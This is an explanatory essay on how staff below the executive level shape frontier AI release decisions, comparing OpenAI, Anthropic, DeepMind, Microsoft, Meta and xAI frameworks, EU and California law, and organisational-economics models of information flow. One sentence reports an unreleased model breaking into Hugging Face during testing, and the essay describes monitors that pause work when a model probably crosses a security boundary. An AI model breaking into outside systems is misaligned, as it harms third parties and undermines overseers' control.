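# How staff below the executive level shape the release of frontier AI models

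## The staff, documents and stages behind a model release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models and sell access to them through chatbots, coding tools and other products. Legislators have begun to define the term in law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, covers the "frontier models" of a California statute and the "general-purpose models with systemic risk" of the European Union's AI Act. Both laws use the amount of computing spent on training to help determine which models they cover. The risks at issue include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

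Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company, whether a few customers or everyone. Executives have the authority to approve a release, but they do not test the model. Before they decide, evaluators have chosen and run the tests, other staff have interpreted the results, someone has written a summary, and a release date has often been set. How much do these staff, rather than the executives, determine the outcome?

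### From training to general availability

Releasing a model involves several decisions spread over months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff or systems) and external deployment. During research the model trains and works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment cut off from the internet. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack channels and its source code, a step that OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

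External deployment also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic accepts that Fable's filters will block some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin. The company therefore had to decide who counts as vetted, which tasks to block and how many false alarms to tolerate.

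A company can also hold back a model, or withdraw it from staff, long before launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites a security incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra. The company had stopped part of the training of its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for very long tasks, then withdrew access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring.

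### Who does the work

Job titles differ between companies, and one person may fill several of these roles. Evaluators design, run and interpret tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. At OpenAI, the preparedness team does this for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* gives the team's task as identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities. When the company advertised for someone to lead this work, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included developing threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about), running evaluations and setting risk thresholds. The post carries considerable influence, although it sits within the Safety Systems organisation, some way below the chief executive.

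Red-teamers try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the company finds faults before anyone else does. Many are outsiders. In its report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI developers describe their practices, OpenAI said it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before launching GPT-4o. Together they spoke 45 languages, and OpenAI gave them successive versions of the model over several months.

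Policy staff write the rules on what customers may do with a model. At OpenAI, the platform safety teams also watch how people use it after release, act against abuse and pass what they learn back to the safety researchers. Model behaviour teams decide how a model should respond, including what it refuses, how readily it agrees and how it talks to someone in distress. They work from a written standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Product managers decide which features to ship, to whom and when, and are responsible for whether customers like the result. Lawyers work out which laws apply and what the company must disclose. Security staff protect the weights from theft and maintain the sandbox. Executives approve, reject or send back what these staff bring them.

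### The order of the documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit public account of how documents pass between these people. It is a safety framework, which is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must happen if it finds them. The framework centers on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.

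The process begins with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts.

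If the model has crossed a threshold, it also needs a Safeguards Report. This report lists the ways severe harm could occur in this deployment, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the notable limits of the information. It must also estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group uses both reports to recommend to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can delay a release.

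At the end of this process, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For models covered by the new laws, OpenAI also undertakes to record why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Safety documentation is also moving earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

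Other companies have broadly similar arrangements. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies share provisions for testing at several points and for internal and external oversight, though their approaches differ. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations of its September 2026 model, and outside evaluators contributed to the risk findings and the launch decision.

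### Formal and real authority

On paper, then, staff recommend and executives decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will refrain if the subordinate knows far more and the two want roughly similar things.

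Their model has one executive, one subordinate and several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one is bad enough that nobody would pick a project blind. The executive learns the facts independently with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed executive picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, if there is a proposal. The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability

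(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the executive learns the facts with probability 0.3 and the subordinate, independently, with probability 0.8. The executive decides based on their own knowledge in 30% of cases. The subordinate controls the outcome when only the subordinate knows the facts, which happens in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8). In the remaining 14%, neither knows the facts and nothing goes ahead. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome nearly twice as often as the executive, despite having no right to decide.

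The figure rests on some strong assumptions. Each person either understands a test result fully or not at all, and their chances of learning are independent. Their interests overlap enough that an uninformed executive does better, on average, by accepting the proposal than by doing nothing. The example also treats 0.3 and 0.8 as fixed. In the full model, the executive checks less when the subordinate is diligent and trustworthy, and the subordinate works harder when the executive interferes less.

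The subordinate is happy with the outcome in more than 0.56 of cases. If the two would favour the same project half the time, an informed executive will also pick the subordinate's favourite in 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 of cases. Counting approvals would give 0.68 and overstate the subordinate's influence, because the executive would have made the same choice alone in those extra cases.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits an AI company badly in one respect. There, things stay as they are when neither the executive nor the subordinate is informed. At a company that has already set a launch date, the AI model may instead ship because nobody found a reason to stop it. But Aghion and Tirole add a qualification that fits fairly well. If the executive can verify the subordinate's information, even an uninformed executive can refuse to approve anything until she has seen evidence that rules out the harmful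 option. A rule that no dangerous model ships without a Safeguards Report works this way. It gives executives some control without requiring them to be experts, provided that they, or someone they trust, can check the evidence.

Overload and urgency have the opposite effect, because an executive with too many projects or too little time learns less about each one. If haste cuts her chance of learning the facts from 0.3 to 0.1, and the subordinate's chance stays at 0.8, the subordinate's proposal determines the outcome with probability 0.72.

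### Four means of influence

Staff exercise this kind of real authority over a release mainly by choosing what to test, judging what a result means, framing the options, and setting the date.

Executives cannot weigh a danger that nobody has looked for. OpenAI, for instance, holds that monitoring a model after deployment may address harmful manipulation better than testing it beforehand. This may well be right, but it means executives will have less evidence about manipulation when they approve a launch.

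Test results also need interpreting. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment". A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Those are reasonable grounds, but a more cautious evaluator could have treated the same score as a warning. Judgements can also become more cautious as evidence comes in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company first thought Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and concluded, after further tests, that it did.

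The staff who frame the options decide what the executives choose between. The Safety Advisory Group aims to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. An executive who is offered a release with two more filters has an easier decision than one who must choose between releasing now and waiting three months, even if the evidence is the same.

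The launch date determines how long staff have to test the model, argue about it and fix problems. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a superior is to rubber-stamp it. They note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have time only to accept it. A product manager who never mentions safety can have the same effect on a safety review by setting a tight launch date.

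### The public evidence

None of this is easy to observe from outside. Company documents give the fullest account, but they describe intended procedure. The *Preparedness Framework* specifies who should receive a Capabilities Report, but not how long they actually had to read it. Such documents also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The 2025 version is a good guide to the company's thinking that year, but it may not reflect its practice now. What companies publish about a particular release may also be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to redact or summarise its findings.

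Testimony and leaks are closer to events but skewed in a different direction. They make conflict look more common than it is, because people testify when there is a lawsuit and tend to contact reporters when something has gone wrong.

Concerns that staff resolve informally leave the least evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's suit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that "in many other times" it had asked for information or more data before its final review. A count of formal requests would miss those other times. A board committee also has more reason than most groups to keep records, whereas there may be no record at all when an evaluator persuades a colleague over lunch to rerun a test.

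Counting how often executives overrule their staff does not reliably show how much influence the staff have. Aghion and Tirole point out that any such count needs a correction for self-censorship, because people who expect a refusal stop asking. If executives never overrule the safety staff, the staff may be getting their way, or they may have stopped proposing anything the executives would refuse.

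## What company rules and the law let staff decide

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves every final decision for "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. OpenAI's rules give no one else on staff the right to stop a release, but staff settle several questions before the decision reaches that level. Other developers divide the work differently, and recent laws require them to put some of that division in writing.

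### Which OpenAI rules are in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest published version. It seems to be still in force in December 2026, with newer requirements on monitoring and security added to it. OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026, but on 1 September, when it announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 update as its framework. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The posts from 7 October to 9 November in OpenAI's *Safety* news feed don't include a new version.

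### From test results to a recommendation

A model needs a Capabilities Report only if OpenAI's framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agentic systems (those that carry out tasks by themselves) that substantially extend what AI can do, even when only staff use them, and significant changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them. Smaller updates are covered only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework applies.

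Judgements about coverage can be wrong. In a related case, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The advisory group also approves the threat models that evaluators build their tests around. It decides when to request a deep dive for a model that may be near a Critical threshold, and it can ask independent experts for their opinions on the evidence.

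OpenAI does not specify who writes the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. Whoever compiles the Capabilities Report decides which observations about the results are noteworthy enough to include. For the Safeguards Report, staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score it has to reach. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, so the staff who wrote the case for one model may already have done much of the work on the case for the next.

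The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of deployment. Even the last option gives the company a way to release the model. The group also considers comparable models from other companies. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Staff who study competitors' models can therefore influence how much protection OpenAI requires for its own.

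### What the leaders and the board can do with it

The group must explain its recommendation to the leaders, but the leaders may still reject the recommendation. They can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a launch by leaving its review unfinished. The leaders decide how much residual risk to accept and whether to pay for further safeguards.

Leadership also appoints the review group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, so a member who has objected to several launches depends on the leaders behind those launches for another term.

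Some staff nonetheless see the group as a check on the company. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them. It addresses the group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and another council as bodies with "oversight responsibility for safety". The group oversees the framework but not the company's leaders.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The advisory group assesses whether they do, but the leaders can reject its assessment. A chief executive who overruled the group to deploy a model would have to claim that the safeguards were good enough or break the promise. This limits the leaders' power to overrule the group, but only if somebody notices when they do.

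OpenAI's employees are better placed than the public to notice whether leaders followed the group's recommendation. They may ask for a summary of the recommendation and the test results, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for the decision but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the two agree.

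The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leaders and has "visibility into processes". It can review decisions and require reports and information from the leaders. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee has asked for delays and more data.

According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original framework of December 2023 set up the advisory group and a dedicated Preparedness team, and required the group to send its reports to the leaders and the board at the same time. Version 2 has no such rule. The group now reports to the leaders, and the committee can ask the leaders for the information it needs. OpenAI's log of twelve key changes in version 2 does not list this change.

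A right to ask for documents is weaker than receiving them automatically, because directors have to know what to ask for. It also leaves the leaders between the staff who found a problem and the directors who could act on it. But the loss may be small if the committee routinely receives the reports anyway.

### Writing the Critical standard during development

The strictest rule in version 2 of OpenAI's framework concerns Critical capabilities. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

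OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level.

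The public documents do not settle whether OpenAI kept its rule. On one reading, the halt applied only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and by late August it had specified many. On a stricter reading, development should have stopped altogether while staff wrote the standard for Critical capabilities, since version 2 did not contain one. On either reading, whoever wrote the security requirements in August also determined which work could resume and when. Staff gain this power when a company sets a threshold before finishing the standard for it, and they then have to draft that standard under pressure.

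### The Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework applies parts of that approach to the company's legal duties.

OpenAI makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. The section on allocating responsibility does not change how duties are divided between people, and it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about a deployment.

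OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Both practices favour caution when the evidence is poor, but someone must still judge what level of risk is acceptable and what the tests have ruled out.

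Lawyers gain the most authority under the newer framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. Under the newer framework, the group may propose updates, as may the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the security and compliance chiefs, the general counsel and the executives. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board committee and the Irish directors, and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days.

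Staff who hold a power through their post can lose it if the post is cut. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is right, one of the staff leaders entitled to propose changes lost their department within two months of the framework's publication.

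### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in giving a named safety role a share of the release decision. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compile a report on a model's capabilities and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two decide whether the model is below the next threshold and whether deployment can proceed. The officer approves training and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of possible breaches.

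If the two decide to go ahead, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, has no vote on individual releases. Its influence comes from electing some of the company's directors and from its right to be consulted when the board changes the policy.

The officer need not be junior to the executives. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models and had the standing to disagree with the chief executive, which an evaluator several levels down might not have. But his appointment also meant that the staff who run the tests did not gain the right to approve a release, and their influence still came through the report.

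In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this policy with version 3. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause in its earlier form. The company said that if it stopped alone, less careful developers might be left in the lead. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

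Under a fixed rule, an evaluator who shows that a model has crossed a threshold has done most of what is needed to trigger the required response. When the company weighs the overall risk instead, that finding is one consideration among several, and the people who write the overall assessment matter more. However, a fixed rule can be badly wrong, particularly if staff wrote it before they understood the danger. Version 3 makes it easier for Anthropic to correct such mistakes, but also to justify disregarding an inconvenient result.

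### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), updated in April 2026, announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers more areas of risk and revises the assessment process. Under the February 2025 version, several councils could advise on and approve a response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. They included the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. Very senior people ran these councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King.

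Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff submit their assessment of the model and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The officers make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do, which is an unusual requirement.

Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team decides on release after research and product staff and other reviewers have examined the remaining risk. The team may approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 provides for risk owners, who are responsible for dealing with particular risks, but sets out no comparable process for getting from a recommendation to a decision.

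The table compares the written rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised theirs since the versions shown.

| Company and version | Who writes the risk report | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Who can be overruled | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff, no named author | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate; board | Advisory group, by leaders; leaders, by board | Advisory group; leaders receive its recommendation; board committee can require reports |
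| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff, no named author | Staff and outside experts give feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or officer, by withholding approval | Staff, by the two deciders | The two deciders, then board and Trust |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff, no named author | Not specified | Governance councils | Governance councils | Staff, by the councils | Governance councils |
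| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, no named author | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | Executive officers or delegates | Staff, by the officers | Executive officers or delegates |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff, no named author | Research and product staff, other reviewers | Leadership team | Leadership team | Reviewers, by the leadership team | Leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

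### What the law requires

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, is more specific about who is responsible for what than most of the companies' own frameworks. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles systemic risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and independently checking that it is adequate.

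The Code describes an arrangement that is presumed sufficient. A board committee or another independent body provides oversight. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role provides an independent check. Companies may use a different arrangement if it is suitable.

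They must also give these people adequate resources, which the Code defines to include staff, money, computing power and access to information. Resources may help an evaluator more than a formal right to object, because a safety team without enough computing time to test a model properly will have little evidence to support an objection. Safety work can be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it monitored.

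The section on responsibility in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework seems to lack detail by the Code's standards. It names companies and one board, but no executive whose job is to monitor the others. However, for European purposes the document is a public summary of a fuller safety framework, so the missing names do not show that OpenAI has failed to assign the work.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less prescriptive. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company, and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes. The law does not specify who should decide, require an independent risk officer or set a minimum budget. OpenAI's *Pacing our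 model development* called for stronger duties to monitor models during training and to protect them from attack, among other changes.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, so the wording of its framework matters. A chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendation without violating a framework that expressly allows it. But releasing a model after the company itself had judged the residual risk unacceptable could be a violation. An employee who wants legal support for an objection therefore needs a written finding that the risk is unacceptable, as well as a private warning.

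Neither the Code nor the Californian law gives safety staff a veto.

### Does an advisory group need a veto?

OpenAI's group has no veto, but it does make some decisions. It approves threat models and settles unclear cases about which models the framework covers. It cannot stop a release if the leaders understand the danger and want to go ahead anyway, which is the case that matters most to critics of the arrangement. Those critics can also argue that the leaders can remove the group's members, or ignore them without anyone outside the company finding out.

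The main argument against a veto is that it would change who gets appointed. Leaders have less reason to avoid appointing a cautious adviser if they can safely ignore the advice. If the adviser can stop a product worth billions of dollars, leaders may choose someone more agreeable or narrow the cases in which the veto applies.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose an advisory group objects to 80% of the releases that should not go ahead, and leaders follow half of its objections. It stops 40% of the bad releases. Now give the group a veto, and suppose the leaders respond by appointing members who object to only 30%. The veto has made things worse. In general, it stops more bad releases only if

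the new members' rate of objection > the old members' rate × the share of objections that leaders follow.

If the leaders had followed nine objections in ten, the new members would have to object to more than 72% of bad releases for the veto to help. If the leaders had followed one in ten, the threshold would be 8%. A veto is therefore most useful where leaders rarely listen, but those leaders also have the most reason to appoint someone who will not use it. The calculation leaves out good releases that a veto might block. It also assumes that reviewers work equally hard in both cases, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, people investigate more when their superiors are less likely to interfere.

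None of these companies' frameworks requires the company to publish how often its leaders follow their safety advisers. OpenAI has committed to documenting its safety advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it should be able to calculate its own rate.

The evidence on appointments is suggestive at best. Anthropic gave the right of approval to a co-founder, and executives ran Google DeepMind's councils. This fits the reply, but both companies may have wanted experienced people. OpenAI's group also consists of company leaders, chosen by the people they advise, so withholding the veto has not made it independent.

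If the board chose the group's members for longer terms, and only the board could remove them, the chief executive would have less opportunity to select compliant reviewers. Directors might still choose badly, but they have less at stake than the chief executive in any one launch date. Sending the group's reports to the board and the company's leaders at the same time, as OpenAI's 2023 rules did, would help even without a veto, because the board would know if the leaders overruled the group.

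OpenAI already uses a stronger rule for activity such as training runs and evaluations. Under the monitoring system it announced in August 2026, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert when there is a sign that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not proved that the model is dangerous. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays the work. A mistaken halt to a launch could do far more damage, which is a fair reason for letting senior people decide, but a weaker reason for letting a launch proceed when the advisory group has asked for more evidence and nobody has yet produced it.

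## How information changes as it moves up an organisation

A test result passes through several people before it reaches the executive who approves a release. Any of them can lose information, leave out the doubts attached to it, slant it or withhold it. Economists and sociologists studied these changes in government departments, companies and NASA long before frontier models existed.

### Loss through layers

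In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock, an economist and former diplomat, compared bureaucracy to a children's whispering game. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes his claim that error "would increase exponentially" as more people relay a message and as it becomes more complex.

If each person in a reporting chain passes on a share k of the information they receive, and it changes hands n times, the share that arrives is kⁿ. When six handovers each keep half the information, about 1.6% arrives. More careful reporting that keeps 80% at each handover raises this to about 26%, and also cutting the number of handovers to four raises it to about 41%.

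These percentages are illustrative and give equal weight to all information, though much of it is not worth keeping. A chief executive would probably learn less from 10,000 test transcripts than from a competent one-page summary.

The damage depends on which findings people leave out. Suppose evaluators produce 100 findings about a model, 80 reassuring and 20 worrying, and the findings pass through four handovers. If each handover keeps a random 80%, about 33 reassuring findings and 8 worrying ones reach the executive. The executive sees less, but the worrying share is still 20%. Now suppose each handover keeps 95% of the reassuring findings and only half of the worrying ones. About 65 reassuring findings and one worrying one arrive. The executive receives more findings than in the first case but gets a much less accurate picture of the model, because the worrying share has fallen to about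 2%.

Anthony Downs, another economist, expected this kind of selective loss. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, so they distort what they tell their superiors. Under many common conditions, these distortions accumulate from level to level, and the people at the top may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, Tullock similarly argued that promotion depends on pleasing superiors, which people do by telling them what they want to hear.

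Downs's paper lists hypotheses without data, condensed from the manuscript of a long book, and he published the full theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The theory covers organisations whose output is not valued by a market, so it does not apply to an AI company as a whole. But Downs extended it to parts of profit-making companies, such as Chevrolet's public relations department. A safety team fits the theory well, since customers do not pay separately for disaster prevention.

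Other economists predicted that a middle manager with more superiors might instead pass more information up, because somebody above would catch any mistake. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested this at a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. Staff submitted ideas online, and middle managers decided which ones senior managers should consider for the whole business. Across 9,765 ideas, managers in steeper hierarchies passed fewer up. Hierarchy made no visible difference to ideas that managers could pursue with colleagues of their own rank. This partly supports Downs and Tullock, but the sample covered only three business units, and managers may treat safety warnings differently from suggestions such as better packaging.

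Warnings can grow more alarming as people pass them on. In the experiments described in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), messages about a risk gradually lost their content as they passed from person to person, while the sense of danger grew. Experiments with networks of people facing a possible disaster gave mixed results. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances spread further at first, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. These experiments are better evidence about talk among colleagues than about reports to a boss.

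Downs's remedy was to give senior officials more than one source. He thought duplicate channels and ways of skipping the middle levels look wasteful but let senior officials check how much the official channel distorts information. In the example above, a worrying finding has a 6% chance of surviving all four handovers. If the evaluator can also write directly to the executive, and half of those messages get through, the chance that the finding arrives by at least one route rises to 53%. This assumes that the two routes fail independently; a second report based on the same team leader's summary would add very little.

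Channels that let staff bypass their managers also have drawbacks. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* considers a superior who fears that the company will replace them with an able subordinate. Such a superior may deliberately hire weaker people. Making staff communicate through their superior reduces the threat of replacement, so a company that opens many direct routes to the top might lead its managers to recruit less capable evaluators.

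A warning also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. According to Brookings, the top of the US Department of Energy had grown from 10 layers and 56 senior executives to 18 layers and 143 executives by the winter of 1998, when news broke of suspected espionage at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Many people in Washington had heard about the laboratory's weaknesses, but it was hard to find anyone accountable for them.

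### Conclusions without their doubts

Information can also change when everybody is honest and nobody leaves out anything they consider important. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a process they called uncertainty absorption, in which somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person cannot judge the inference and can only decide how far to trust whoever made it.

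Suppose a company treats a model as potentially dangerous if it completes a difficult hacking task in at least 20% of attempts. An evaluator runs 40 attempts, and the model succeeds in six, or 15%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The evaluator writes that the model scored 15%, "below the threshold, with considerable uncertainty". The team leader reports only that it scored below the threshold, and the executive hears that it has no dangerous hacking ability. Each version, except perhaps the last, is a fair summary of the one before, but the executive is not told that the true rate could be above 20%.

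March and Simon also saw turning evidence into conclusions as a source of power, because whoever does it decides what everyone above them will treat as fact. This is one way subordinates gain real authority over a release.

March and Simon's *Organizations* mainly offers propositions about organisations rather than tests of them. Uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions without the underlying evidence, is also partly what specialists are for. An executive who insisted on redoing every inference would need to become an evaluator. But a summary can include the range as well as the score, and the result that would have changed the conclusion.

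### Advisers who want something different

An adviser who reports directly to the decision-maker may still deliberately distort information if they want a different outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such an adviser can credibly say when there is no direct penalty for lying and the decision-maker cannot check what they say.

In their standard example, the adviser knows a number m, and the decision-maker knows only that m is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. For a model release, m could be the amount of protection the new model needs. The decision-maker, an executive, wants to provide exactly m. The adviser, a cautious safety lead, wants m + b, where b measures how far their interests differ. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the amount they want and the amount the executive provides.

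A precise report is not credible here. If the executive took the adviser's figure at face value, the adviser would inflate it by b. The executive would learn to discount the figure, and the adviser would inflate it further. A rough report, such as "low", "medium" or "high", can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that reports are rough in this way in every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone.

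When the executive hears a category, the best response is its midpoint. An adviser whose m falls exactly on the border between two categories must be indifferent between them, so m + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, derives the consequence: each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the narrowest has width w, then N categories fill the whole range when

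N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be greater than zero, N categories are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 1/20, three categories give 2 × 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four give 1.2. The adviser can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages. "Low" covers values of m from 0 to about 0.13, "medium" runs from there to about 0.47, and "high" covers the rest.

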